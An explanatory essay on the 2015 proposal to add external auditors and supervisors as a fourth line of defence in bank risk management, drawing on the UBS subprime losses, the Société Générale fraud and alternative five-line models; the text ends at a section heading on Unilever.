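# The "four lines of defence" proposal: external auditors and supervisors as a further line of risk control

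## The three lines of defence, and the auditors and supervisors outside them

The three lines of defence is a scheme for dividing the work of risk management inside an organisation. Banks and insurers use it most. The first line is the staff and managers who run the business and own the risks they take. The second line is risk management, compliance and similar functions, which set limits on the business and monitor it. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board of directors. External auditors and public supervisors also examine banks, but they are outside the scheme. In December 2015 Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto proposed counting them as a fourth line, in a paper for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. How much the proposal would change depends on what the three internal lines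 can do by themselves and on what external auditors and supervisors were already doing.

### One loan, seen from each line

Suppose a bank is considering a €20 million loan to a property developer. A lending officer collects the developer's accounts, has the building valued and proposes an interest rate, and the head of corporate lending approves the loan. These two are the first line. The best-known definitions of the lines come from *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control*, published in January 2013 by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. Under these definitions, the managers who own a risk also run the daily controls on it and correct those controls when they fail. If lending officers have been skipping valuations, the head of corporate lending has to fix that.

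The risk department, in the second line, set limits in advance (say, €50 million for any one borrower and 15% of all lending for commercial property) and tracks how close the bank comes to them. Compliance staff check who really owns the developer and where its money comes from. Both groups have some distance from the lending business, but they work for management and may design or change the controls themselves, so the IIA concluded that they "cannot offer truly independent analyses" to the board. For example, a risk officer who helped write the lending policy is badly placed to tell the directors that it is sound.

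That task falls to internal audit. A year later, internal auditors review a sample of loans that includes this one. They check whether the officer followed the procedure, whether the risk department's limits made sense, and whether anyone enforced them. They don't approve loans or set limits, so they are not checking their own work. They give the board assurance, which is an informed opinion that controls or statements are sound, given to someone who relies on it.

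A trading desk divides the work in the same way. Traders and the desk head take the positions, a market-risk team caps how much they may lose, and internal audit reviews both. According to *The 3 Lines Model* (2023), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, the business side and control staff often clash over risk appetite, meaning the amount and kind of risk the firm is willing to run. They disagree because the business sees risk as the way to earn revenue, while control staff look first at what could be lost.

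In practice, the lines are less clearly divided. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international committee of bank supervisors, put legal and human resources departments in the second line in its 2012 version, but the IIA's 2013 diagram includes neither. *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis* (Zhivitskaya, 2015), a doctoral thesis based on interviews and fieldwork in London financial firms, found disagreement about which functions belong in which line, but none about the need to keep risk management and internal audit separate. Many organisations outside finance are less strict about this separation. In the late-2025 survey of all sectors behind the IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise*, 32% of respondents said that their head of internal audit also oversaw or had duties in at least one second-line function.

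The board sets the risk appetite and receives reports, but it is not one of the lines. It would not normally see a €20 million loan. The risk department tells it how much of the 15% property limit the bank has used, and internal audit gives it an opinion on whether the lending controls work. FMSB notes that in the model's early years, boards concentrated on the internal audit reports and kept access to the heads of risk and compliance without going through the chief executive.

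All of this comes from people on the bank's payroll. Zhivitskaya, who interviewed 15 non-executive directors (board members with no management job in the firm), found that their information came "almost exclusively from within the firm". Internal auditors' independence is limited in a similar way. IIA Switzerland's *Enquete 2026* (2026) surveyed internal audit departments in the German-speaking countries. Asked to whom the head of internal audit answers as an employee, 45% named the chief executive and only 13% named the board's audit committee, though respondents could name more than one. About 92% still considered their independence fully secure. The others complained of finance chiefs who interfered with audit plans and chief executives with a say in the head auditor's bonus, and several remarked that no employee can be fully independent of an employer.

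### The two outsiders

An external auditor is an outside accounting firm that gives an opinion on a company's financial statements, usually because the law requires one. The company pays for the audit, but the auditor acts on behalf of the shareholders, who cannot inspect the books themselves. In the United Kingdom, the shareholders normally appoint the auditor, and the auditor addresses the opinion to them. At companies listed in the United States, the board's audit committee hires the auditor, and the auditor addresses the opinion to the shareholders and the board.

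The auditor checks whether the accounts show the €20 million loan at the right value, with enough set aside for the risk that the developer will not repay. The auditor also looks at the controls that produce those figures. But the auditor has little reason to object to a reckless loan that the bank has valued and disclosed correctly, and in a large bank an error of a few million euros may be too small to affect the audit opinion.

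A supervisor is a public authority that examines individual firms and can order them to change. Strictly speaking, a regulator writes the rules, though one body often does both jobs. A supervisor acts for depositors, policyholders and the financial system rather than for shareholders, and it can ask whether the bank should be lending like this at all, which the auditor does not. British supervisors also read board minutes and sit in on board meetings, Zhivitskaya reports, to find out whether non-executive directors ever challenge management. They can require a review by outside experts, or "skilled persons", under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000.

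Several of the directors she interviewed, however, thought the supervisors were looking for the wrong thing. One recalled being asked how often the board sent a management proposal back, and answered that having to do so would be a failure, since a good board settles such matters earlier. Another said that directors had become very concerned about which of their questions went into the minutes. If supervisors treat minutes as evidence, people may start writing them with supervisors in mind.

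Supervisors differ most clearly from the other parties in their power to give orders. *Three lines of defence* (Turner, 2022) describes how the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, fined Citigroup US$400 million. The OCC found that the bank had lacked adequate risk management and internal controls for several years. The failings it listed included unclear roles and a failure to establish effective front-line units, independent risk management and internal audit, which amounts to a finding against all three lines. The OCC then ordered the bank to write down who was responsible for risk in each front-line and risk unit, and the Federal Reserve issued its own order. Citigroup pledged to spend US$1 billion over several years to fix the problems. An internal auditor who had found the same faults could have reported them to the board,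 but could not have compelled anyone to act.

External auditors and supervisors matter most when the problem starts with a firm's leaders. Turner's example is Wells Fargo, whose employees opened accounts in customers' names without their consent, under pressure from sales targets and bonuses. The bank eventually dismissed more than 5,300 people over the practice, but it had also dismissed some who reported it. All three lines failed to prevent or stop the fraud. Turner doubts that any internal scheme could have done so, because risk, compliance and audit staff have nobody to turn to when the leadership encourages or ignores the misconduct. In such cases, Turner writes, external auditors and regulators are the next layer of defence.

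### Where the model came from and how far it spread

Nobody knows who invented the three lines. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, lists theories that trace the idea to the military, sport and quality control, and says it probably emerged in the late 1990s or early 2000s. The Basel Committee described something similar in 1999. One of the earliest explicit mentions dates from 2003, when the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, said in a policy statement that a number of firms had adopted the approach. Turner points out that firms were doing this before any regulator told them to. The FSA's description differs slightly from the IIA's 2013 version, which gives internal audit a reporting line to the board. In the FSA's description, each line, including internal audit, reported to different executives.

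The financial crisis of 2007–09 turned a habit of some firms into an expectation. Regulators blamed boards and senior managers for ignoring the risks in their strategies, and they wanted a structure that would embed risk management throughout a firm. The Basel Committee built the three lines into its 2011 principles on operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems. The European associations of internal auditors and risk managers had published a version of their own in 2010, and the IIA adapted their diagram for its position paper. After that paper, writes Eulerich (2021), in *The new three lines model for structuring corporate governance*, the model's worldwide advance was hard to stop. (The IIA revised it in 2020 and dropped the word "defence".)

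Surveys have found high adoption of the three lines model. Schuett reports a survey by Bantleon and colleagues of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which some 88% had implemented the model, including 96% of those at financial institutions. A 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries found 75% adoption, and the IIA's survey of late 2025 found 72% using the current version to divide second-line from third-line work. These figures probably overstate adoption somewhat, because most respondents are internal auditors, who work in organisations that have an internal audit function and belong to the profession that promotes the model. In 2022, however, Schuett found no public sign that the big technology companies or the AI research laboratories had implemented it, although the big technology companies all seemed to have internal audit.

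The model's wide use is also poor evidence that it works. Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, call its effectiveness "untested", and Schuett looked for good studies of whether it reduces risk and found none. The closest evidence he could offer was research on internal audit alone. One such study surveyed chief audit executives at 37 multinational companies in Germany and found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. This finding concerns perceptions, and only one of the three lines. In a 2013 passage that appears in Rhizome's *Who’s on first, what’s on second, who’s covering third?*, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards observed that many banks had adopted the system with regulators' encouragement, and that it seemed to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security".

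### Outsiders as "additional lines" before December 2015

The IIA had already described a role for outsiders before Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line. The diagram in its 2013 paper shows external audit and the regulator beside the three lines, and a short section of the text covers them. The IIA wrote that outside groups "can be considered as additional lines of defense" and that they provide assurance to shareholders, the board and senior management. It also noted that regulators sometimes assess the first, second or third line directly.

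This came with two qualifications. Outsiders count only "when coordinated effectively", and the risk information they gather is generally less extensive than what the internal lines cover, because their missions are specific. With the loan, for example, the external auditor wants to know its value in the accounts, while the bank's own staff also have to worry about fraud, money laundering, the concentration of lending in property and whether the computer system recorded the right interest rate.

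In July 2015, five months before the fourth-line proposal, the IIA returned to the subject in *Leveraging COSO Across the Three Lines of Defense*, a paper by Anderson and Eubanks for the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). COSO, a private American body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, publishes a widely used framework of 17 principles for internal control. The framework gives little guidance on who should do what, so the paper divides the work on each principle among the three lines. Its section on outsiders follows the 2013 text closely but is more guarded. It starts with the statement that external parties are not formally among the three lines. Outsiders now "could be" considered additional lines, and they provide "important views and observations" where the 2013 text had "assurance". The change may be only editorial, but "assurance"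 is a technical term in the profession, and Anderson and Eubanks would have noticed that they were dropping it.

Anderson and Eubanks also wrote, as the 2013 paper did not, that nobody should treat auditors and regulators as substitutes for the internal lines, because an organisation is responsible for managing its own risks. The worry is that a lending chief who expects the supervisor to catch bad loans may look less hard for them.

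Both papers' advice on coordination is almost entirely for the company. The IIA's professional standards oblige the head of internal audit to share information and coordinate with outside providers of assurance, so that together they cover everything without doing the same work twice. According to Anderson and Eubanks, internal auditors may rely on an outsider's work if they understand what the outsider did and found, and how independent and competent the outsider is. They may also plan their own work to suit an external auditor's needs, though the board should weigh the cost. Neither paper makes any recommendation to the supervisor or discusses what the supervisor and the external auditor might tell each other.

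The idea that outsiders could, under certain conditions, serve as further lines of defence had therefore been published almost three years before Arndorfer and Minto wrote. Their paper added a fixed place for the outsiders in the scheme and a request that internal audit, external audit and the supervisor regularly exchange information.

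## What Arndorfer and Minto proposed in 2015

The proposal for a fourth line was not official policy, and no bank or supervisor had to act on it. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*, state that the views are their own and not necessarily those of the Financial Stability Institute, the Basel Committee or the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Arndorfer worked at the BIS and Minto at Utrecht University. The Financial Stability Institute published the paper in its occasional papers series and three of its staff reviewed it, which suggests that people there took the idea seriously. According to RENFORCE Blog's *Why is “four” better than “three” when it comes to the lines*, a summary from Minto's university, the IIA had expressed great interest in the model and was going to comment on it.

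Arndorfer and Minto's paper makes an argument and presents no new data. They found no earlier studies of a four-lines model, so they drew on published accounts of banking scandals, international standards and other people's surveys. They discuss banks and insurers but analyse only banks in detail.

Arndorfer and Minto start by noting that the IIA designed the three lines for organisations of every kind. Banks are unusual because they stand between savers and borrowers, and they are so closely linked that trouble at one can spread to others. Supervisors also deal with almost every aspect of how a bank organises itself. A general model leaves all of this out, so Arndorfer and Minto think it may fit banks badly.

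### Four weaknesses, two banks

Arndorfer and Minto identify four weaknesses in the three lines as banks practised them, and nearly all their evidence comes from Société Générale and UBS. Société Générale lost €4.9 billion through the unauthorised trades of Jérôme Kerviel, which it discovered in January 2008. UBS lost far more on securities tied to American mortgages. Its supervisor at the time was the Swiss Federal Banking Commission (SFBC), and SFBC's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) puts the write-downs for 2007 and the first half of 2008 at about US$42.8 billion. (UBS also lost money to a rogue trader in London in 2011. The paper mentions that case in its introduction, and FINMA's *UBS trading losses in London* (2012), from the SFBC's successor, describes serious control failures there too. The four weaknesses draw only on the mortgage losses.)

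The first weakness is that traders and their managers are responsible for controlling risk but earn their bonuses by bringing in revenue. Arndorfer and Minto suggest keeping bonuses small and paying them only to people who have met a control target. They do not say how a bank should pay a trader who meets the target but makes no money.

The UBS example they give under this heading is really about information. As the bank's mortgage positions grew, top management heard about it in watered-down form or not at all. There was better evidence on pay. In its report to shareholders, quoted by Lanka Business Online, UBS conceded that pay had given staff "insufficient incentives to protect the UBS franchise long-term". At Société Générale, Kerviel received a bonus of €60,000 for 2006 and asked for €600,000 for 2007, according to International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth*. The SFBC,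 however, found no evidence that UBS managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks just to earn more. The managers believed the positions were safe. Pay may still have mattered, since people who earn more by growing a business have little reason to question a position that looks safe.

The second weakness is that risk and compliance staff may not be independent. Most risk departments formally report to the board, but they deal with senior managers from day to day, and over time they may come to see things as the traders do. Arndorfer and Minto cite Anderson and Eubanks on this point but give no case of their own. UBS would have been an example. The SFBC described risk controllers there who were under daily pressure from traders to decide quickly and favourably, and who tended to carry out their checks "as speedily and sparingly as possible".

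Third, these staff may lack the skills to challenge the business. Trading jobs pay more and attract more experienced people, so the person checking a complicated pricing model may understand it less well than the person who uses it. As evidence, Arndorfer and Minto recount that the back office and risk control inquired several times about oddities in Kerviel's trades, that he gave untruthful answers, and that nobody pressed him hard enough.

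According to Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by its internal inspectors, Kerviel bet on the direction of share indices and hid the bets behind fictitious trades that seemed to cancel them out. He deleted each one before anyone had to confirm or settle it, then entered a new one. The inspectors counted 947 fictitious trades. On seven occasions when questioned, he backed up his answers with forged emails. His desk had a risk limit of €125 million, but his real position reached €49 billion in January 2008.

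Lack of skill explains only part of this. The inspectors concluded that control staff had mostly followed their procedures but had not systematically looked beyond them. According to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*, a parallel review by the accounting firm PwC found that control resources had not matched the level of trading. Some of the worst lapses were in the first line. In early 2007 Kerviel's desk had no manager for two and a half months, and he used the time to build a position of €5.5 billion. The new manager had no specific knowledge of trading. Société Générale found that he never consulted the database of daily trades, which would have exposed the fraud.

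The last of the four is about internal audit. Internal auditors cannot examine everything every year, so they rank the bank's activities by risk annually and audit the riskiest more often and more thoroughly. The ranking depends on their experience and judgement, and if they get it wrong, they will spend their time on the wrong activities. The example is again UBS, whose internal auditors reviewed the desk that traded mortgage-backed derivatives and found weak controls, but then took several months to finalise their report.

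This example does not quite fit its heading either, because the auditors chose the right desk but reported too late. The source is UBS's report to shareholders, a summary of a longer report to the SFBC. According to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, Group Internal Audit was one of the two departments that prepared the longer report. The account of the delay is credible, because the auditors had no reason to invent a delay of their own. The paper's remark that the late report was otherwise of good quality deserves more caution if it comes from the same source.

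### The regulatory triangle

Arndorfer and Minto propose putting the external auditor and the supervisor together in a fourth line of defence and connecting both to internal audit. They call this arrangement the "regulatory triangle". Each of the three shares information with the other two. The business units and the risk and compliance departments are not part of the triangle.

The €20 million property loan shows why this might help. Internal auditors may know that lending officers have been skipping valuations. The external auditor knows how the bank arrived at the loan's value in the accounts. The supervisor may know that similar loans at other banks are going bad. Each fact might seem minor to the person who holds it, but together they suggest that the bank has overvalued its property loans. Arndorfer and Minto call the lack of such an overview the Achilles heel of the three lines.

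The relationship between the external auditor and the supervisor was already the most developed in 2015. In Switzerland, the supervisor had long left on-site examinations to licensed external auditors. In the United Kingdom, the two had begun to meet more often, though some on both sides thought they could be franker. The relationship is partly a hierarchy, because the supervisor judges whether external audits are adequate and may be able to set their scope. But each can also help the other. The auditor examines the bank's controls in more detail than most supervisors have the staff to do. The supervisor can tell the auditor before the audit which areas worry it, so that the auditor can question managers more closely about them. The two can meet alone or with the chair of the board's audit committee. Arndorfer and Minto would also like external auditors to check figures they often do not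 audit, such as the capital ratio, which compares a bank's own funds with its risks and may be the number outsiders watch most closely.

In some countries, the law obliges external auditors to report serious matters to the supervisor. Arndorfer and Minto point out that this is workable only with a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for someone who passes on confidential information in good faith. Without one, an auditor can report through the bank's management or ask the board in advance for permission to speak to the supervisor, but neither option is much use if the managers are the problem.

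The main benefit of cooperation between internal and external auditors is less duplicated work. If national rules allow it, an external auditor may use internal auditors' work after judging how competent and independent they are. The bank should agree in writing, and the internal auditors should promise confidentiality and disclose anything that threatens their objectivity. The external auditor still has to supervise the work and challenge its findings. Arndorfer and Minto are wary of too much reliance on internal auditors and advise external auditors to do more of the work themselves. Internal auditors can also learn from the external auditor's experience of other firms in the industry.

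The proposal adds most to the relationship between internal audit and the supervisor. In 2012 the Basel Committee called for regular communication between them about a bank's risks and weaknesses. Arndorfer and Minto write that in practice information went only from internal audit to the supervisor. Internal auditors handed over what the supervisor had the authority to demand, and the supervisor used it mainly to judge whether internal audit was doing its job. Under the new model, the supervisor would receive as much information as if it were part of the bank and share what it knew in return.

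### The supervisor as assessor and colleague

This would give the supervisor two roles, which Arndorfer and Minto call vertical and horizontal. In the vertical role, the supervisor assesses the quality of internal audit from above, as it already does. In the horizontal role, it deals with internal auditors as equals, and both sides describe the risks they see and what they are doing about them. The supervisor is responsible for managing this relationship and overcoming the auditors' reluctance to disclose confidential information.

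Arndorfer and Minto expect auditors to volunteer more information if the supervisor is open with them. They cite social psychology research that found people disclose more to those they trust and who confide in them in return. They acknowledge that the literature contains contradictory findings, and that bankers have little reason to disclose information unless they gain something by it. Personal confidences also differ greatly from an employee telling a public authority something that could get the employer fined.

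An internal auditor might reasonably worry that what they say in a frank conversation with the supervisor will later appear in a critical assessment. Arndorfer and Minto therefore suggest that the supervisor assign collaboration and assessment to different people or teams. They do not settle what the collaborating team may tell the assessing team. The separation would give the auditor little comfort if the collaborating team passed everything on, but if it passed nothing on, the people responsible for acting might not hear about a serious problem. A workable rule would probably let the collaborating team keep minor matters to itself and require it to report serious ones, but the auditor would then have to guess which matters count as serious.

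Arndorfer and Minto want internal auditors to have the safe harbour protection that external auditors have in some countries. Without it, they write, internal auditors would not cooperate and the model would fail. But a safe harbour protects people only from legal action, so it cannot stop a chief executive from passing over an auditor for promotion. The IIA Switzerland survey found that many heads of internal audit in the German-speaking countries answer to the chief executive as employees.

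Arndorfer and Minto also see a need for rules on sharing information, though they don't draft them. The rules would have to specify which categories of information the three parties must share, may share and must keep to themselves. They would also have to set procedures for requesting confidential documents, protecting them and limiting who receives them. One risk is that a supervisor, trying to be helpful, tells one bank's internal auditors something confidential about another bank. Arndorfer and Minto want formal, documented meetings, which either side could also call at short notice.

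They end with a list of features that they think should be mandatory:

- **Regularity.** The three parties define the terms and scope of their contact. They exchange information before and during an audit, and hold extra meetings when necessary.
- **Quality.** They give each other feedback afterwards on how useful the exchange was. Someone also regularly assesses whether each party is still independent and objective, for example by looking at how the bank appointed its external auditor.
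- **Authority and scope.** The supervisor can request any type of information that the internal or external auditors hold. All three jointly set the scope of the audit for the subject under review, share their methods and discuss the most important plans for putting things right.

How a bank and its supervisor apply the list should depend on the bank's size and activities.

Joint scope-setting is the most far-reaching part of the proposal. If the supervisor helps to decide what internal audit will examine and then assesses internal audit, it is partly assessing its own choices. Under the three lines model, internal auditors don't design controls, for the same reason. Using separate supervisory teams for the two tasks would help a little, but both teams would still belong to the same authority. Arndorfer and Minto say elsewhere that each party must remain able to do its own work independently,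 but they don't explain how this fits with a scope that all three have agreed.

### How well the outsiders were doing

A fourth line can only be as good as its auditors and supervisors, and the paper includes discouraging figures about both. Those on auditors come from the *Report on 2014 Survey of Inspection Findings* (2015) by the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR), which brings together the national authorities that inspect audit firms. Seventeen of these authorities reported on 148 audits of systemically important financial institutions, meaning those whose failure could endanger the wider system. Inspectors found deficiencies in 27% of audits when they looked at how the auditor had checked the valuation of investments and securities. The figure was also 27% for the testing of internal controls, and 17% for the money set aside against bad loans. In all, 60 of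 the 148 audits (41%) had at least one deficiency.

A deficiency usually means that the auditor gathered too little evidence for the opinion, or missed or failed to deal with a possible material accounting error. It does not mean that the accounts were wrong. IFIAR also warns against applying these rates to audits in general, because many inspectors deliberately choose the areas hardest to audit. In the same survey, 47% of 948 audits of listed companies had deficiencies, so there is no sign that auditors did worse at the big financial institutions.

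Even so, valuation and control testing are two of the subjects a supervisor would most want to hear about from an external auditor. Arndorfer and Minto accept that the evidence raises the question of whether anyone should rely on external auditors' work. They hope closer contact will improve that work, and they report that the Basel Committee found better audits where auditors and supervisors had a closer relationship. This correlation could arise simply because countries with capable supervisors also tend to have capable auditors.

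The figure for supervisors comes from a survey in which 70% had access to audit information, either directly or through the bank, but only 50% reviewed it as part of their regular inspections. The survey's source is unclear because the text credits the Bank of England, while the footnote cites a presentation by Frerejacque and Lincoln of the World Bank's Centre for Financial Reporting Reform. The 50% could refer to all supervisors, in which case two in seven of those with access did not regularly review the information, or only to those with access, in which case half did not. Either way, many supervisors already had information that they were not using, and a new channel would not by itself make them use it.

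### What the authors warned about

Arndorfer and Minto include several warnings in their paper. The first is about moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the consequences of a mistake. They write that new duties to disclose could lead the parties in the fourth line to change their behaviour for the worse and so weaken the controls. They refer only to "anecdotal evidence" and do not describe the change, but a supervisor might, for example, examine a loan portfolio less closely, believing that the external auditor has already done so. An external auditor who knows that the supervisor will read every report might write blander ones, much as the directors Zhivitskaya interviewed had become careful about what went into the minutes.

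They also warn that more information can make controls less effective. Supervisors can read only so much, and they could miss an important report among many routine ones.

Arndorfer and Minto also warn that a supervisor belonging to a bank's control system may find it harder to judge that system objectively. Constant contact may tempt it to influence the bank's strategy or business model, which they regard as undue interference in a private company's decisions. The boundary between supervision and interference is hard to draw. A supervisor that asks why the bank has lent so much to property developers is doing its job, but if it asks every month, the bank may take the question as an instruction. Outside critics later raised their own objections, and Minto returned to the subject in 2018.

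### UBS's late audit report

The late report at UBS is a good test of the triangle because the internal auditors had looked in the right place and found something wrong. Arndorfer and Minto do not name the desk, but their description fits the one that made collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To make a CDO, a bank pools mortgage-backed securities and sells claims on the pool in slices. The bottom slice takes the first losses and pays the most interest. The top slice, called "super senior", loses money only after the slices below it have lost their full value, and it pays very little. Outside investors did not much want the super senior slices, so UBS kept them. According to the SFBC, UBS held about US$50 billion of them just before the crisis, and they accounted for about US$21.7 billion of its write-downs.

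Senior managers did not see the danger building up. The slices were rated AAA, the highest credit rating, so the bank's main risk measure treated them as almost riskless and important internal reports left them out. The figures also excluded positions that the bank considered fully hedged, although some of those hedges covered only the first 2–4% of losses.

If the triangle had been in place in early 2007, the internal auditors, after finishing their work on the desk, could have told the SFBC about the weak controls they had found while their report was still going back and forth for approval. They could have done this at their next regular meeting with the SFBC or at a special one they called. The SFBC could then have asked UBS when it would correct the controls and, unlike the auditors, could have ordered it to do so. The months of delay would have mattered much less.

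Internal auditors who had just examined the desk could also have told the SFBC that its information was wrong. UBS held growing mortgage positions on its own books, contrary to what it had told the SFBC, according to SGB's *Neuster Bericht der Finma zeigt grobes Managementversagen bei UBS*, a Swiss trade-union federation's summary of a later official review. This is probably the strongest argument for a direct channel, since a supervisor that depends on management for information may not find out when that information is wrong.

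But much depends on what the auditors would have said. The SFBC found that internal audit had reviewed the investment bank many times without warning of the risks in subprime mortgage securities. The auditors had repeatedly criticised the bank's infrastructure (mainly its computer systems) and the way it approved new business. The SFBC concluded that the poor infrastructure had hindered risk control but had not caused the losses.

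The complaint about approvals was more important. UBS approved CDO deals one at a time and at a late stage. It did the same with one type of hedge for the super senior slices, and often considered the hedge only when it already held the securities. The SFBC thought that a full review of these transactions as a new line of business might have led to a cap on their volume. An early audit finding could therefore have reduced the loss if the auditors had told the supervisor about the approvals, the supervisor had insisted on a full review, and the review had produced a cap before the desk acquired most of its US$50 billion. All of this would have had to happen within a few months, because the holdings were still growing in the first half of 2007.

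The SFBC might not have insisted either. UBS had repeatedly discussed and rejected limits on the size of its balance sheet, and even in hindsight the SFBC considered this a legitimate business judgement. Arndorfer and Minto want supervisors to keep this kind of restraint, but here it would have made the fourth line less useful.

Information flowing the other way would have helped even less. The SFBC paid particular attention to the two big Swiss banks, but FINMA (2009) found in its review of the crisis that the SFBC, its predecessor, had been weak at identifying risks early and at carrying out measures. In a 2008 speech published by FINMA, the head of the SFBC said that the subprime trigger, the speed and the scale of the crisis had surprised the whole supervisory community, including his own staff. The SFBC therefore had no warning to share. The external auditor might have used the draft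 report to test the desk's valuations harder, but questioning them in early 2007 would have meant arguing against the rating agencies and most of the market.

Internal audit gave one warning about the central problem. UBS closed its in-house hedge fund, Dillon Read Capital Management, in May 2007, and an audit found that the fund had been delinquent in measuring and reporting risk, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. The SFBC reports that, during an analysis of the fund's losses, internal audit told the group's risk committee that a AAA-rated CDO was not like other AAA debt, because the slices beneath it can disappear quickly in a falling market. Investigators found no sign that anyone followed this up. The committee did ask for a thorough analysis of the investment bank's positions, the "Deep Dive", but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

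With the triangle in place, the SFBC could have heard the same warning and asked the committee how it was responding. The fourth line might have helped most here. But if the warning came after the fund's closure, UBS had at most three months left before August 2007. The desk wrongly believed it could sell its holdings at short notice.

### Which weaknesses better information would reach

Of the four weaknesses, the triangle does most to address the one in internal audit. Regular meetings reduce the harm from a late report. A supervisor also sees many banks, so it can help internal auditors rank risks by telling them which activities have caused trouble elsewhere. This benefit disappears when everyone has missed the same risk, as happened with subprime mortgages. Setting scope jointly could then make things worse, because the three parties are less likely to find problems outside the areas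 they agreed to examine.

Better information would do less to fix the lack of skills among risk and compliance staff. An external auditor who knows how other banks value a complicated security can help internal audit ask better questions about it, but the staff who accepted Kerviel's answers were outside the triangle. The triangle can share an alert only if it reaches internal audit, and most of the alerts in his case did not. In November 2007 the derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to Société Générale about his trading. The bank found that only the desk manager among Kerviel's superiors knew of the correspondence, and that he paid it too little attention. A more senior manager had heard in July of two cash borrowings of €500 million each, an abnormally high amount, and had not reacted.

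The proposal would do little to make the second line more independent. A chief risk officer whose concerns senior managers ignore gets no new route to the supervisor, because the new channel runs through internal audit. The regular independence checks in the paper's closing list cover only the three parties in the triangle. Supervisors could already look into how risk staff report and who decides their pay.

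The triangle does almost nothing to change pay incentives. A trader might take fewer risks if discovery became more likely, but bonuses would still reward revenue. Arndorfer and Minto's own remedy is a control target that staff must meet before they receive a bonus. A bank can adopt this target by itself, without a fourth line.

Arndorfer and Minto nearly concede this. They accept that an improved version of the three lines, with better incentives for independence and professionalism, would help overcome the existing deficiencies. They argue that incomplete information would remain, and the fourth line is meant to solve this problem. Their case is therefore narrower than the list of four weaknesses suggests. It is strongest where someone inside the bank knows of a problem but the people with the power to act do not.

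UBS fits that description only in part, because much of the relevant information was not secret. The SFBC found that the bank's own research analysts had published plenty of material from which a reader could have concluded that the subprime market was getting worse, and had given investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?". But the analysts did not expect AAA-rated securities to be affected, so they did not warn about those UBS was keeping.

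## Other models with more than three lines

Between 2011 and 2021, consultants, accountancy bodies and academics published several models with more than three lines, the first of them before Arndorfer and Minto's. Most either bring in outsiders, such as external auditors and regulators, or give a line to people already inside the organisation, such as the chief executive, the board or a second team of internal auditors.

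The two families of models address different concerns. Writers who think that a company's leaders escape responsibility for risk tend to count those leaders as a line of defence. Others worry that everyone checking the company also depends on it, so they add a line from outside the company.

### Giving the top of the company a line

The five-line idea seems to have started with Sean Lyons, a specialist in what he calls corporate defence. He published it in October 2011 in a paper for the Conference Board, an American business research group. DeLoach (2015), in *Defining the Five Lines of Defense*, found no earlier author who had proposed five lines.

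Lyons objected that boards and senior executives shared the blame for the financial crisis but had no line of their own. In January 2015 he made this argument to the Basel Committee, which was consulting on governance principles for banks. *Response to Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Consultation* (Lyons, 2015) keeps line managers as the first line and risk and compliance as the second. Internal audit is the third, executive management the fourth and the board the fifth. Each line monitors the others and reports on them, so a higher line can still catch a problem when a lower one fails.

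The chief executive of the bank with a 15% limit on commercial property lending might want to raise it because the loans are profitable. Under the three lines, the risk department can object, and internal audit can later tell the board whether management heeded the objection. Under Lyons's scheme, the chief executive, as the fourth line, must also assure the board that the new limit fits the strategy it approved. The board, as the fifth line, must satisfy itself that this is true. If the loans then go bad, the directors will find it harder to argue that the risk department was responsible for limits.

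Lyons's model adds nobody new to check the loans. He accepts that the three lines model already recognised an oversight role for executives and directors, so he mainly changes their status. He also puts the board's audit and risk committees in the third line, beside internal audit, and asks the board in the fifth line to oversee them, so some directors would be overseeing themselves.

Tim Leech and Lauren Hanlon arrived at a similar list in 2016, which they called the Five Lines of Assurance. Their lines are work units, specialist units (such as the risk department), internal audit, the chief executive with the other top executives, and the board. In a 2019 guest post for the Conference Board's *On Governance*, Leech argued that the usual model assumes a weak first line. He compared it to factories of decades ago that relied on an inspection department to find defects in their products. In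 a strong first line, managers would assess the risks to the company's main objectives themselves and regularly report them to the chief executive and the board.

In Leech's version, each important objective has an owner, who is either a top executive or the head of a work unit. The owner reports the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after controls are applied. Specialist units design the process and help maintain it, and internal audit tells the board whether it is reliable. At the bank, the head of corporate lending might own the target for growth in property loans and would have to report that defaults were becoming more likely, without waiting for the risk department to notice.

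This would get information to the board sooner if the head of lending were candid. But that person probably earns a bonus for meeting the same target, which is the first weakness Arndorfer and Minto found in the three lines. Much would then depend on internal audit, which was already responsible for checking.

DeLoach, of the consultancy Protiviti, proposed a different set of five lines. He had in mind breakdowns such as a manager running a unit as a closed fiefdom, or a chief executive ignoring warnings from the risk staff. His first line is the "tone of the organization", the combined effect of leaders, middle managers and staff on how people treat risk. Business managers are the second line, risk and compliance the third, and internal audit the fourth. Executives and the board together form the fifth, though DeLoach accepts counting them as two separate lines.

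DeLoach blames a flawed tone for nearly every serious breakdown in risk management, including Enron, Barings and the *Challenger* disaster. Tone may matter this much, but it is a line only in a loose sense, because it is not a person or department that can examine a loan, report to the board or be held responsible afterwards.

A more basic difficulty with making executives a line is that they are sometimes the problem. An article from the consultancy Treliant, which also counts executive management as the fourth line and the board as the fifth, gives an example. Its author, a former chief risk officer, once worked with a chief executive who decided alone to outsource private client information to a watch-listed country to save money. The firm eventually reversed the decision, but the contractor may have kept some of the information.

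A fourth line made up of top executives would have helped little here, since its most senior member had made the decision. The board could have stopped it, but only if somebody told the directors. The same author had seen few supervisory examinations that tested how well boards carried out their risk duties. If boards need such tests, these models still depend on an outsider to check their highest line.

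### Two tiers of internal audit at Unilever

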